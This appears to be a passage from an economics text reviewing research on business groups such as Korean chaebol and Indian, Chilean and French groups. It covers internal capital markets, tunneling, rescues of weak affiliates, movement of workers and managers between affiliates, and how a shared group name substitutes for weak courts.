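A family that owns most of every affiliate would bear most of the loss from such waste, but one that controls an affiliate with a tenth of the cash-flow rights is in much the same position as Scharfstein and Stein's chief executive. The family may also want a large group for its own sake. Lee and colleagues mention the social and political standing that comes with size and the chance to fill the top jobs at each new firm.

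### The usual test and its limits

Researchers can rarely observe the transfers, so they usually infer them from investment. A typical study estimates an equation like

investment = *k* + *x* × (own cash flow) + *y* × (other affiliates' cash flow) + *z* × (Tobin's Q),

with investment and cash flows divided by some measure of size, such as assets or sales. Tobin's Q stands in for how good a firm's investment opportunities are. A stand-alone firm that can't borrow easily has to invest out of its own earnings, so for such firms *x* should be positive. If an affiliate invests more when other affiliates earn more, *y* is positive, and the group has an internal capital market.

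*y* can be positive whether or not the market is efficient. In the example, electronics invests an extra dollar for every dollar steel has under winner-picking, and steel does the same with electronics' money under the cross-subsidy. The estimate of *y* would be the same in both cases, although winner-picking doubles the group's profit and the cross-subsidy eliminates it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out which affiliates receive the money and how good their projects are.

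Tobin's Q is a noisy measure of a firm's investment opportunities. The firm's own cash flow is also hard to interpret, since a firm whose products are selling well has both more cash and more reason to expand. Choi, Han and Lee (2017) argue in *Investment and Cash Flows in Internal Capital Markets* that this is less of a problem with other affiliates' cash flow, because a typical chaebol in their sample had about thirty firms in about twenty industries. That is a fair point, but affiliates that sell to each other will still tend to have good years together.

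### Korea before the 1997 crisis

Shin and Park (1999), in *Financing constraints and internal capital markets*, used Korean data from 1994 and 1995 to show that chaebol affiliates' investment depended less on their own cash flow than stand-alone firms' investment did, and that it rose with the cash flow of other affiliates. Later papers disagree about whether the money was used well. Choi and colleagues cite the study in one place as evidence that chaebol used their money efficiently, and in another as showing that internal money helped many firms with relatively poor opportunities. The study is good evidence that chaebol had internal capital markets in those years, but it doesn't establish how well those markets worked.

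In a 2005 draft, Lee, Park and Shin reached a much harsher verdict: weaker affiliates were spending money that stronger ones had earned. They used 376 yearly observations of affiliates from 1992 to 1996 and compared each affiliate's investment and cash flow with its industry's. When an affiliate's own cash flow was lower by 1% of its sales, it invested about 1.1% to 1.2% of sales more. When the typical cash flow of the other affiliates was higher by 1% of sales, it invested about 1% of sales more. The pattern came mainly from the half of affiliates with weaker cash flow, which invested about 1.7% of sales more for the same increase in other affiliates' cash flow.

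But "weak" here means low cash flow, and a young firm building a large factory also has low cash flow. Dividing by sales makes this worse, because a firm that has barely started selling will have very high investment and probably very poor cash flow relative to its sales. The direct measure of prospects, the median Q of other firms in the industry, was not significantly related to affiliates' investment in any period. The draft therefore shows that money went to firms short of cash, as bank loans also do, but not that those firms had bad projects.

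Three years later, the same economists came to the opposite conclusion. In *Disappearing Internal Capital Markets*, Lee, Park and Shin (2008) concluded that chaebol had been good at picking winners before the crisis, and the version published in 2009 still describes the pre-crisis allocation as efficient. They used data from the same Korean provider but changed most of the definitions.

| | 2005 draft | 2008 draft |
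|---|---|---|
| Years before the crisis | 1992–96 | 1993–96 |
| List of chaebol | The thirty largest in 1996 | The thirty largest in each year |
| Measure of investment | Growth in fixed assets plus depreciation, divided by sales | Capital spending, divided by total assets |
| Measure of prospects | Median Q in the firm's industry | The firm's own Q |
| Affiliates with more cash of their own | Invested less | Invested more |
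| Affiliates that invested more when others had cash | Mainly those with low cash flow | Those with high Q |

In the later draft, an affiliate counted as having good prospects if its Q was above the median both in its own chaebol and among all the firms in the sample. These affiliates invested more when the rest of the group had more cash, while the others showed no clear response. Stand-alone firms' investment in those years was not significantly related to their own Q, so the chaebol seem to have been better than the outside market at matching money to opportunities. However, the single affiliate with the highest Q in each chaebol got no detectable preference, which fits this interpretation less well.

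The later design is better, because an industry's Q can be a poor guide to a particular firm. But a firm's own Q depends on its share price, and investors will pay more for an affiliate if they expect the group to support it. A high Q can therefore be partly a result of the group's money. I would not rely much on either conclusion, because reasonable changes to the definitions changed the answer.

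### Korea during the crisis and afterwards

In November 1997, South Korea stopped defending its currency and asked the International Monetary Fund for a rescue. The interest rate on three-year corporate bonds jumped from 14.1% to 24.3% in December. A group's own money should be most useful when outsiders aren't lending, so Almeida, Kim and Kim (2015), in *Internal Capital Markets in Business Groups*, used the crisis to test whether it helps. They also collected records of affiliates buying shares in one another, which let them observe some of the transfers directly.

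These share purchases rose from about 1% of chaebol assets in 1996–97 to 2.5% in 1998–99. After the crisis, the money tended to go to affiliates in industries with a high Q. A one-standard-deviation increase in industry Q was associated with additional transfers worth 2.6% of the recipient's assets. The researchers found no such pattern before the crisis. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that chaebol were already directing money to affiliates with better prospects in the early 1990s, although they could have been doing so through loans and guarantees.

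The researchers then matched affiliates with stand-alone firms that had looked similar before the crisis. Annual investment fell from 10.4% to 6.7% of assets at the affiliates, but from 10.6% to 2.1% at the matched firms. Affiliates with better prospects than the median in their chaebol hardly cut investment, while those with worse prospects cut it by 5.7% of assets. Chaebol with plenty of liquid funds accounted for the affiliates' smaller decline, which is what we would expect if internal money was the reason for it.

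Almeida and colleagues also considered other explanations. Affiliates did no better than similar firms in the downturn of 1992–93, when credit was still available, which suggests that they were not just better at coping with recessions. Their outside debt and equity did not grow significantly faster than those of the matched firms, which suggests that friendlier bankers were not the reason either.

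An earlier draft, Almeida and Kim (2012), shows that the investment gap between affiliates and other firms depends heavily on the matching. Investment fell by 3.1% of assets at the 107 affiliates and by 4.2% at all 434 other firms, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap is large only when the affiliates are compared with similar stand-alone firms, which cut investment much more than the rest. Matching is the right approach because the two populations were very different, but the matched firms were still smaller than the affiliates, so the comparison is imperfect.

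As a check, the researchers also sorted the draft's matched stand-alone firms into imaginary chaebol that copied the real ones. In the real chaebol, affiliates kept investing more if the group was diversified or if its other firms had plenty of cash. Neither factor made a difference in the imaginary chaebol. The type of firm in cash-rich groups therefore doesn't alone explain why those firms kept investing.

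Almeida and Kim point out that keeping up investment is a success only if the projects are good. They found that affiliates' cash flow, relative to their industries, stayed higher than the matched firms' by about 3% of assets for up to three years. Around the start of the crisis, affiliates' shares lost 36.7% of their value, compared with 47.8% for the matched firms. Neither result suggests that the chaebol were wasting money on bad projects.

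Lee and Lee (2002), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Allocation*, came to the opposite conclusion about the same kind of transfer. They studied share purchases between affiliates of the thirty largest chaebol from 1997 to 2001 and found no sound economic rationale for the purchases and no strong positive relationship between them and real investment. Government policy may explain part of the disagreement. After the crisis, the government made chaebol reduce their debt to less than twice their equity, and an affiliate can improve its debt-to-equity ratio by selling new shares to another affiliate, without making any real investment. The policy does not as easily explain why the money went to industries with a high Q.

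The reforms also restricted guarantees and cross-shareholdings between affiliates. In the 2008 draft, the link between an affiliate's investment and other affiliates' cash flow disappears for 1999 to 2005. Affiliates' average debt fell from 75% to 59% of assets, and Lee, Park and Shin (2009), the published version, reports that public debt markets replaced the internal ones. But the government had forced the change, and the researchers thought it left affiliates unable to make full use of their opportunities, so it supports the institutional-voids defense less than it first appears to.

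The link between an affiliate's investment and other affiliates' cash flow returned weakly in later data. Choi and colleagues studied 2001 to 2013 and found that when other affiliates' cash flow rose by 1% of their assets, an affiliate's investment rose by 0.05% of its own assets. The response to its own cash flow was about four times as large. When they restricted the data to 1999–2005, they found no significant link either.

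*Internal capital markets, corporate investment, and the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports a pattern much like that of 1998. Chaebol affiliates cut investment less than similar stand-alone firms did. Affiliates with high market-to-book ratios invested more and lost less of their share value, a relationship that did not appear among stand-alone firms. South Korea had far better financial institutions in 2020 than in 1997, so a permanent institutional void does not explain the pattern well. Internal money may be most useful as a reserve for emergencies, which rich countries also face.

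### Money goes where the family owns more

A controller can favor affiliates because they have good projects or because the family owns a large part of them. Choi and colleagues tried to separate these motives using official ownership data. On average, the family held 20% of the cash-flow rights in an affiliate and 41% of the control rights, counting indirect holdings.

Affiliates in which the family had larger cash-flow rights invested more when the rest of the group had cash, especially if their prospects were good. If the family held half of an affiliate's cash-flow rights and the affiliate's market-to-book ratio was above the group median, the estimates imply that it invested an additional amount equal to about 0.35% of its assets for each additional 1% of cash flow elsewhere in the group. With the same family stake but worse prospects, the figure was about 0.13%. If the family held only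 a tenth, the response was close to zero whether prospects were good or bad. The chaebol therefore seem to have favored affiliates with good prospects mainly when the family had a substantial stake in them.

The wedge had a different effect. An affiliate with no wedge invested 26 cents of each additional dollar of its own cash flow, while one with a wedge of 60 percentage points invested only 12 cents. Choi and colleagues suggest that the family may have moved part of the difference to affiliates with a smaller wedge. But the estimate is only weakly significant, and they didn't trace the money. The affiliate could also have repaid debt or kept the cash.

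They also found that affiliates invested less, after adjusting for their investment opportunities, when the family had larger cash-flow rights. They interpret this as less overinvestment, since a family that bears more of the cost has less reason to make unprofitable investments just to enlarge the group. Selection could produce the same result, since families tend to put firms that need a lot of capital at the bottom of pyramids, where their own stake is small.

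The evidence on oversight is more direct. Among affiliates with poor prospects, only those without an audit committee invested more when the rest of the group had cash. But Korean law requires an audit committee at firms with assets above two trillion won, so firms with and without one also differ a lot in size.

### Rescues and shared risk

Propping, a transfer that keeps a troubled affiliate alive, might make sense even though it looks like a cross-subsidy, because one affiliate's failure can hurt the others. Gopalan, Nanda and Seru (2007), in *Affiliated Firms and Financial Support*, found that Indian groups used loans between affiliates mostly to support financially weak ones. They also found that after a group's first bankruptcy, the surviving affiliates raised less outside money, invested less, earned less and became more likely to fail themselves.

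Suppose a group lends $10 million to a failing affiliate and will recover only $6 million. The loan itself loses $4 million. But if the affiliate's default would raise the other firms' borrowing costs by $7 million, the rescue leaves the group $3 million better off, and even the minority shareholders of the lending firm may gain.

This finding is a better reason to rescue a failing affiliate than to have a group. When one affiliate defaults, lenders become wary of the others because they know that the affiliates depend on each other, or because they take the default as a sign that the family can't or won't pay. A stand-alone firm's failure would do less damage of this kind. The finding also weakens the argument that separate firms are useful because the controller can let one go bankrupt without harming the others. And a manager who expects a rescue has less reason to avoid financial trouble.

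Groups could also share risk in ordinary years, with lucky affiliates helping unlucky ones so that everyone's profits are steadier. This would be most valuable where firms can't easily borrow through a bad year. In *Business Groups and Risk Sharing around the World* (2005), Khanna and Yafeh found substantial evidence of risk sharing in Japan, South Korea and Thailand but little in other countries, and groups did not share more risk where financial markets were weaker. This is a real problem for the defense of groups as a form of insurance. If groups shared risk to make up for weak financial markets, Japan should have been one of the least likely places to find it, because its markets were among the most developed in the sample.

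### Telling support from extraction

A loan from a rich affiliate to a poor one looks the same in the accounts whether the family wants to rescue the borrower or strip the lender of its assets. In *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002) used Indian data to distinguish these motives indirectly.

The researchers began with changes that affected a whole industry. Suppose demand for cement rises so much that a cement firm of a certain size should earn $10 million more. If a stand-alone firm earns the full extra $10 million and an otherwise similar affiliate reports only $7 million more, the other $3 million may have gone elsewhere in the group. The researchers then checked whether other affiliates' profits rose at the same time, and which affiliates these were.

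The direction of transfers helps distinguish mutual insurance from tunneling. If affiliates insure each other, money should go from lucky firms to unlucky ones, regardless of the family's stake in each. If the family is tunneling, money should go from firms where it has low cash-flow rights to firms where it has high ones, and seldom the other way. Bertrand and colleagues found the one-way pattern expected from tunneling. Much of it appeared in non-operating profits, which include interest and one-off gains and are easier to shift than sales.

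In *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, Siegel and Choudhury (2012) challenged this method of detecting tunneling. The method assumes that an affiliate and a stand-alone firm in the same industry would respond to a shock in the same way if no money moved between affiliates. But firms in the same industry can have different strategies. A cement maker with its own brand and long contracts will gain less from a sudden rise in prices than one that sells on the spot market. After accounting for differences in strategy, Siegel and Choudhury no longer found evidence of pervasive tunneling in Indian groups.

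Their objection makes affiliates' weak response to shocks in their own industries look like poor evidence of tunneling on its own. A one-way flow toward firms with a larger family stake is harder to attribute to strategy alone, because the differences in strategy would have to line up with the ownership chain. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain how common tunneling was in India.

Another approach is to look at share prices, which, unlike changes in reported profits, show who investors think gained and lost. Choi and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Bae, Kang and Kim of acquisitions by Korean affiliates. The acquiring firm's minority shareholders lost money, while the controlling owners gained because their other affiliates rose in value.

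Loan records are better still, when they exist. *The Internal Capital Markets of Business Groups* (Buchuk and colleagues, 2014) uses data on loans between Chilean affiliates. Affiliates that borrowed inside their group invested more and had a higher return on equity than other firms. Controlling shareholders had higher cash-flow rights in the borrowers than in the lenders, as tunneling predicts. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the lenders' minority shareholders lost out, and they pointed to Chile's strict regulation and disclosure rules for such loans as a likely reason. Lending to affiliates in which the controlling shareholders have larger stakes is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove tunneling.

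### When a wedge makes a transfer harmful

Suppose the family holds a fraction *a* of the cash-flow rights in the firm that sends the money and *b* in the firm that receives it. The sender gives away one dollar, and the recipient turns it into *r* dollars. The family loses *a* dollars and gains *br* dollars, so it makes the transfer whenever *r* is greater than *a*/*b*. The shareholders of both firms together gain only if *r* is greater than 1.

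| Family's stake in the sender | Family's stake in the recipient | Return per dollar that the family requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $1.00 | Moves money only to good projects |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | $1.00 | Moves money only to good projects |
| 12.5% | 50% | $0.25 | Also funds projects that lose most of the money |
| 50% | 12.5% | $4.00 | Refuses nearly all good projects |

In the second row, the family has a wide wedge in both firms and still chooses correctly. A wedge distorts the direction of transfers when it is wider in one firm than in the other. Even when no money is wasted, a transfer can harm the sender's other shareholders. They lose 50 cents of each dollar sent if the family owns 50% of the sender, and 87.5 cents if it owns 12.5%.

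The last row changes if the family can divert half of the recipient's revenue to itself, as it could in firm B. The family then gets about 56 cents of every dollar the recipient earns, so it will send money down the pyramid for any project that returns more than 89 cents per dollar invested. Diversion therefore removes the family's reluctance to fund firms at the bottom, but it also makes the family willing to fund some projects there that lose money.

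The terms of the transfer matter as much as the stakes. If the recipient pays a fair price, by repaying a loan with proper interest or by handing over shares worth a dollar, the sender loses nothing and the family gains only *b*(*r* − 1), which is positive only when the project is good. So without diversion, a family that has to pay fair prices will pick the right projects regardless of the size of the wedge.

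Fair prices are hard to enforce in the countries where internal funding is supposed to be most useful. A loan to a firm that no bank would lend to has no market interest rate to compare it with, and outsiders can't easily value shares in an unlisted affiliate. Chile's disclosure rules may have kept loans between affiliates fair even though controlling owners held different stakes in the lender and the borrower. A group that discloses little in its accounts, in a country with slow courts, faces no such check. A transfer from a firm with a wide wedge between the controlling owner's voting rights and equity stake to a firm with a narrow one then deserves suspicion, even when the recipient needs the money.

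## How groups move workers and managers between affiliates

A new affiliate needs people as well as money, but people are harder to move because a manager can refuse a transfer, and an engineer who knows how to run a cement kiln may be of little use to an insurance company. The institutional-voids defense of business groups included managers from the start, but economists first studied how groups move money. The best evidence on workers is more recent and comes from government records that link workers to their employers.

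### What the outside labor market may lack

Employers know their own workers far better than outsiders do, and they try hardest to keep the good ones. An outside employer therefore has reason to suspect anyone who is easy to hire, and offers less. The lower offers give good workers another reason to stay, which further weakens the pool of available workers. Reliable certificates and search firms limit this problem, but emerging markets often lack them. A business group that moves an engineer from one affiliate to another can ask her former managers about her work.

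A worker who leaves a firm takes her training with her. If a firm spends $10,000 to train a technician and gains $4,000 a year from it, she has to stay for two and a half years before the firm breaks even. A family with twenty affiliates only needs her to stay somewhere in the group, and it can spread the cost of a school over all twenty. Hyundai's training center for technical staff fits this logic. For managers, the usual example is the Indian group Tata. Du, Masulis and colleagues (2024) recall in *Executive Talent Allocation across Family Business Group Affiliates* that Khanna and Palepu used Tata in 1997 to show how a group can offer management training where little is available. Du and colleagues put the average tenure of Tata's executives at 27 years, compared with 12 at the mining company Rio Tinto. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but expensive training is easier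 to justify for someone who will stay that long.

A group that recruits and trains people centrally can also rotate them between affiliates. Japanese business groups (keiretsu) combine lifetime employment with frequent moves between posts. After a few moves, the central office has seen how a manager performs in different businesses and under different bosses, which is better information than most certificates provide.

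Hiring can also cost as much as six months of wages, according to an estimate cited in *The Internal Labor Markets of Business Groups* (Huneeus, Huneeus and colleagues, 2019). Dismissal can lead to severance pay and a dispute with a union. Moving someone from a shrinking affiliate to a growing one avoids much of the cost of both hiring and dismissal.

Cestone, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Growth Opportunities*, built a simple model of this. Demand for affiliate A's product rises, while nothing changes at affiliate B. The central office can hire outsiders for A at a fixed cost per person, or move people from B at almost no cost. Only some of B's workers have the right skills and live close enough.

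Suppose a worker earns $30,000 a year, hiring an outsider costs another $10,000, and one more worker at affiliate A would bring in $38,000 this year. A stand-alone firm in A's position would lose $2,000 by hiring, so it would turn away the extra business. If a worker at affiliate B brings in only $32,000, the group gains $6,000 by moving her to A. As more people move, an additional worker becomes less valuable at A and more valuable at B. The moves stop when the two values are equal or when B runs out of suitable people. The group hires outsiders only if another worker at A would still bring in more than $40,000.

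The economy gains that $6,000 too, because the worker now produces more. But if a worker at A would bring in $45,000, the firm would have hired an outsider without B. Having B saves the group the hiring cost, but the outsider doesn't get the job. The model counts only the group's profit, so it leaves out the outsider's loss.

### France: a large competitor closes

French records link nearly every private-sector employee to an employer, and an annual survey identifies firms under common control, or group affiliates. Affiliates are 5% of French firms but have 40% of the jobs. Between 2002 and 2010, about 800,000 people a year moved from another firm to an affiliate, and roughly 200,000 of them came from another affiliate of the same group.

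Workers might move between sister firms because the firms are close together or employ the same kinds of people, even if moving within a group is no easier. To account for this, Cestone and colleagues compared workers who moved between the same occupations and the same places. Workers from a firm's own group were still about 8 percentage points more likely than others to end up at that firm. Affiliates varied widely around this average, and most showed no preference for workers from their own group.

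For a cleaner test, the researchers looked for events that suddenly gave an affiliate a reason to hire. They used closures of large competitors, because a closed firm's customers have to buy from someone else. They found 100 such closures in 84 industries. Each firm had employed more than 500 people in normal times and then lost at least 90% of its workforce within a year. The researchers excluded cases where more than 70% of the lost jobs reappeared at a single other firm, since these were probably takeovers or name changes. They followed 6,863 affiliates in the affected industries.

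In the year before a competitor closed, 5.7% of the typical affiliate's new workers came from its own group. That share was 1 percentage point higher one year after the closure and 1.5 points higher two years after, relative increases of 17% and 26%. Most new workers still came from outside the group. The affiliates had not been growing unusually fast before the closure, so they probably had not driven the competitor out of business.

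The extra internal hires were mostly engineers, other technical professionals and skilled manual workers. Internal hiring of administrative managers and unskilled workers did not increase. As the model predicts, the extra hires came mainly from the group's less productive affiliates and those that had been investing little.

Affiliates benefited from their group's workers mainly when those workers were nearby. The median affiliate's group employed only one person in the same commuting area but in other industries, so half of the affiliates had practically nobody nearby to draw on. These affiliates neither hired more internally nor grew after the closure. Among the quarter of affiliates with the most group workers nearby, market share rose by almost 0.3 percentage points from an average of 1.4%. Belonging to a group with many industries did not help unless its workers were close by. Affiliates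 with nearby workers did not grow more when the rest of the group had plenty of cash, so internal funding probably doesn't explain the result.

The evidence on growth is weaker than the evidence on hiring. Affiliates with many sister firms nearby may differ in other ways that help them respond to an opportunity. The researchers also still found the rise in internal hiring with both alternative statistical methods they tried, but the increases in employment and market share became much less clear with one of them.

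### Closures, layoffs and dismissal rules

In a companion study, *Insurance Between Firms*, Cestone, Fumagalli and colleagues (2016) asked what happens when the affiliate itself closes or lays off much of its workforce. For each possible new employer, they compared the flow of workers from a closing affiliate with the flow between the same two firms at least four years earlier. This controls for any lasting connection between the two firms.

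When a group firm closed, the share of its departing workers who went to a given firm rose by almost 12 percentage points more if that firm belonged to the same group. The average outside employer took 3.9% of departing workers. In ordinary years, managers were the most likely to move within the group, but closures had the largest effect on manual workers. They tended to go to more productive affiliates and growing industries, and were less likely to go to heavily indebted affiliates.

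French dismissal rules helped the researchers find out why. A firm with at least 50 employees that dismisses ten or more people within 30 days has to negotiate a plan with the unions to find those people new jobs, which makes layoffs considerably more expensive. When affiliates closed, internal moves increased more at those just above the 50-employee threshold than at those just below it. Since some firms deliberately stay below 50, the researchers also used each firm's size from at least four years before the closure, when it presumably didn't expect to close, and found the same result.

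When a firm closed, the risk of unemployment was about 34% lower for workers leaving a group affiliate than for those leaving a stand-alone firm, and the difference was largest for manual workers. But workers who moved within the group lost more hours and annual pay than those who found jobs elsewhere, while hourly pay changed by about the same amount. This comparison covers only people who found work. Some who moved within the group might otherwise have been unemployed, and they may be better off even with shorter hours.

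If groups can move people instead of dismissing them, employment at affiliates should be steadier over the business cycle. Faccio and O'Brien (2021), in *Business Groups and Employment*, used 19 years of data on firms in 50 countries and found that affiliates' employment fell less in recessions and grew less in booms than that of other firms. To check whether group membership explained this, rather than the kinds of firms that join groups, they compared firms that joined a group with firms whose planned entry into one fell through. They think internal labor markets explain the pattern better than internal financing does, but their data covered firms' total employment, so they could not follow individual workers.

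### Chile: top earners and export prices

Chile is closer than France to the economies that the defense of business groups describes. Huneeus and colleagues used unemployment-insurance records from 2004 to 2015, which cover every formal private-sector job, and matched them to 29 business groups. The records don't include job titles, so the researchers treated the best-paid quarter of each firm's workers as its top workers.

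Researchers studied workers who left an affiliate for another firm. On average, each sister firm that hired any of these workers took 11.5 of every 100, while each outside firm that hired any took 2.1. Much of this gap reflects differences between the firms. After adjusting for size, pay and other characteristics, the researchers still found a gap of 4 percentage points, and almost 6 for top workers.

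The researchers used changes in export prices to test whether these moves follow opportunities. Suppose a firm's exports in 2004 were 70% wood pulp and 30% fish meal. If the world price of pulp rises by 10% and the price of fish meal stays the same, the firm's export prices rise by 7% on average. Chilean firms are too small to have much influence on world prices, and the researchers excluded trade with Chile when measuring those prices. A firm's own hiring is therefore very unlikely to have caused the price change.

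When one firm's export prices improved by one standard deviation relative to another's, the flow of top workers toward it increased by 3.2 percentage points more if both firms belonged to the same group. The effect was strongest at the top of the pay scale. Top workers who moved within the group in response also received raises of 6% to 7%. Similar workers already at the destination firm also gained about 2 percentage points, so most of the raise was specific to the person who moved.

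The evidence on productivity is less convincing. Most affiliates were unlisted and published no accounts, so Huneeus and colleagues used average pay as a proxy for productivity. After an affiliate received a top worker from its own group, its other workers' average pay was 9.4% higher than at comparable firms that had hired a top worker from an unaffiliated firm. With a broader set of comparison firms, the difference was only 3.6%. Pay did not clearly change at the affiliates that lost the worker. But a firm can also raise pay because it is sharing higher profits, and a group may send its best people to firms it already expects to do well. The abstract of the published version, *The internal labor markets of business groups* (2021), calls the productivity evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

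The Chilean results do not fit well with the insurance explanation from the French study. Insurance would predict that workers move more when their own firm is in trouble, but top workers in Chile moved less. Neither distance nor tenure, which usually makes dismissal more expensive, had a clear effect on their moves. The two studies may have found different services, with Chilean groups moving skilled people quickly to where they are most useful and French groups keeping ordinary workers employed where dismissal is costly.

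Huneeus and colleagues changed their explanation slightly between versions. In the 2019 version they emphasized know-how and management practices that workers carry from firm to firm, but in the published abstract they emphasized general management skills. The change matters because any employer can use general skills, so a group needs some other advantage over an outside employer, such as knowing which managers have those skills.

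### Executives in family groups

Du and colleagues studied executives at listed firms around the world. Affiliates of family groups hired 17% more executives in total than comparable stand-alone firms but 14% fewer from outside the group. The researchers also assembled artificial groups from similar stand-alone firms and found that executives moved between firms considerably more often in the real groups than in the artificial ones.

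Executives tended to move from older and more successful affiliates to younger, weaker ones with less cash, especially fast-growing firms at the bottom of a pyramid. An affiliate that had increased its investment in sister firms was also more likely to send them executives. Du and colleagues found no such pattern in groups that no family controlled.

This may not conflict with the French study, where workers left the less productive affiliates, because a skilled machinist is most useful where orders are growing, while a good manager may be most useful where something has gone wrong. The moves could also be a form of cross-subsidy, with the group's best managers spending their careers on businesses that should close. The direction of the moves is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart would require comparing what the receiving firm gained with what the sending firm lost.

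### Do these results show an institutional void?

In France, the closures increased internal hiring most clearly among technical staff, whose qualifications are among the easiest to check. The country also has good engineering schools, working courts and reliable records of what people have studied, so groups were probably not hiring internally mainly to make up for missing certificates. The likelier explanation is that skilled people are scarce everywhere and take time to find and train.

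The dismissal results fit the word "void" even less well, because strict employment protection is an institution that exists and is enforced. Cestone and colleagues cite research by Sharon Belenzon and Ulya Tsolmon showing that groups are more common in countries where such protection is stricter. Groups have an advantage there because the law makes dismissal expensive. They aren't evading the law when they move workers to other affiliates instead, since the French rules are meant to help workers find another job. But a group would have less reason to do this in a poor country where labor laws are weak or unenforced.

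Chile is only slightly better evidence for the defense, because it joined the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in 2010, halfway through the study period. The worker records also leave out informal jobs, where missing contracts and credentials should matter most.

The evidence supports the claim that hiring and dismissal are costly and that groups are good at avoiding these costs. It is plausible that this makes groups especially useful in emerging markets, but these studies don't establish it. Researchers would need to show that internal moves are more valuable where certificates are worth less or business schools are scarcer. Neither a study of one country nor an average across 50 countries provides that comparison. Tata and Hyundai offer training, but so do large companies in Germany and the United States, so training alone doesn't show that groups fill a void specific to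 poorer countries.

### Pay and bargaining power

Huneeus, Larrain and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership networks and labor income*, found that group affiliates in Chile pay more than other firms, even after adjusting for firm size and lasting differences between workers. The pay gap also appears when a firm joins or leaves a group. It is larger for top workers, so pay is more unequal inside affiliates.

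The researchers interpret the higher pay as a sign that people with valuable skills can produce more when they can use those skills across a whole group. Affiliates may also earn more for other reasons, such as market power, and share some of the extra income with their staff. Both explanations predict higher pay, but only the first implies that the group's workers produce more.

Higher pay also doesn't necessarily mean that workers have more bargaining power. If one family owns three of the five factories in a town, a worker at one of the three has four other possible employers, but two of them belong to the same family and have little reason to bid against her present boss. If she falls out with the family, only two possible employers are left. Her position is weaker still if her skills are useful mainly inside the group, because they earn her less elsewhere.

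The same skills can also give her some leverage. A top manager who knows how the group works is hard to replace, and Huneeus and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this is why such managers got raises when they moved. French workers are also legally protected from being transferred to another affiliate without their consent, and the parties usually agree in writing that the worker keeps her seniority. On balance, the evidence suggests that top workers gain pay and ordinary workers gain security. It doesn't show what an ordinary worker's wages would have been if the affiliates had competed for her.

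### Do groups keep talent from other firms?

When a business group keeps its managers for decades, other firms have fewer experienced managers to hire. The group thus helps create part of the institutional void it fills, and the shortage gives it another reason to rely on its own managers.

Du and colleagues reasoned that if entrenched groups were absorbing a country's talent, affiliates would hire more executives from outside than other firms do, but they found that affiliates hired fewer. This doesn't rule out hoarding, because a group can also keep talent from other firms by holding on to the people it already has. They also found that executives leaving an affiliate tended to go to sister firms, while those leaving stand-alone firms tended to join large, successful affiliates. Executives therefore seem to move into groups more than out of them, although this may simply be because those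 affiliates offer better jobs.

When a competitor closes, an affiliate with sister firms nearby can staff up quickly and take the closed firm's customers while a stand-alone rival is still recruiting. Cestone and colleagues note that labor-market frictions widen this gap between groups and their rivals. Customers benefit from the affiliate's speed, but the stand-alone firm may lose business even if it is no worse at making the product.

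Groups that train people may also supply talent to other firms when those people leave. A country with no business schools could be better off with Tata's training than without it, even if Tata kept most of the people it trained. That depends on how many leave and how many would have learned the job elsewhere.

### Managers and the wedge

Training and rotation would work just as well without a wedge, and they don't require separate firms. Cestone and colleagues expect internal labor markets to be even more active inside a single company with many sites. They say that splitting a group into separate firms makes it harder to move people, partly because the law protects minority shareholders and partly because a court may hold the parent liable for a subsidiary's debts if the two are run too much like one firm.

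Even so, Huneeus and colleagues found in 2019 that top workers' moves between affiliates responded more strongly to export prices in groups with a larger average wedge, and when the firm they left controlled the one they joined. They used the wedge to measure how many layers a group has, and argued that a tall hierarchy lets good managers use their knowledge more widely. If they are right, the stronger response is due to the layers rather than the wedge itself.

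Families may also move managers between affiliates because they want loyal executives. A family that owns an eighth of a firm but makes all its decisions needs a chief executive who will carry them out, even when they hurt the other shareholders. Someone who has spent twenty years in the group and depends on the family for the next promotion is more likely to do this than an outsider. Both this explanation and the previous one predict that managers will move down the pyramid, and the Chilean data don't show which is right.

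Moving good managers to the bottom of a pyramid is not tunneling in the usual sense, because it takes something valuable from firms where the family owns more. As with money, a family that takes nothing beyond its share of profits gains from such a move only if the manager is worth far more at the bottom. Families that routinely make such moves must either expect very large gains there or have some other way to benefit. The sending firm's minority shareholders would have trouble measuring their loss, because giving up a good manager, unlike lending money, leaves no entry in the firm's accounts.

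## How a group's name and internal trade replace weak courts and missing information

The family that controls a business group can order one affiliate to lend money to another or to give up a manager, but it can't order customers, banks or foreign partners to trust the group. These outsiders don't need much trust in a country with good courts and independent product tests, because a buyer can check a product beforehand or sue afterwards. Where buyers can do neither, they have to judge whether the seller would lose more than it gains by cheating them.

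### Why ten businesses can make a better promise than one

Suppose a pressure cooker maker can save $12 million by using cheap steel for a year, after which customers find out and leave for good. Their trust is worth $2 million a year in profit. At an interest rate of 20%, losing that profit every year is like losing $10 million today (2 ÷ 0.2), which is less than the $12 million saved, so the company cheats. Customers who expect this won't pay for good steel, which also hurts an honest owner who can't prove he is honest.

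Suppose a family puts one name on ten businesses, each earning $2 million a year from trust. If a scandal over the cookers would drive customers away from all ten, the family would lose $100 million to gain $12 million, so it keeps using good steel. Honesty would still pay if the cooker business lost all of these profits and the other nine lost only a little over 2% of theirs.

But the family could cheat in all ten businesses at once. If cheating brings in $12 million in each, the family gains $120 million and loses $100 million, so the shared name doesn't deter it. The name helps only when the temptation to cheat differs between businesses or comes at different times. If cheating brings in $12 million in one business but only $4 million in each of the other nine, cheating in all ten gains $48 million and still loses $100 million. This is a reason to diversify, since whatever makes it tempting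 to cheat on cookers probably doesn't affect an insurance company in the same year.

A shared name guarantees less when the family owns less of the firms that use it, so the guarantee is not an argument for a wedge between the family's control and its ownership. A family that owns half of all ten businesses weighs a gain of $6 million against a loss of $50 million. If it owns half of the cooker company but only 12.5% of each of the others, the potential loss falls to $16.25 million.

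Lenders and business partners can rely on a group's name, as customers do. A bank that has no audited accounts to read may still lend to a new affiliate if it thinks the family would repay the loan to protect its credit elsewhere. Gopalan, Nanda and Seru found that outside funding dropped after an Indian group's first bankruptcy, which suggests that lenders hold one affiliate's default against the others.

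### When the name stops working

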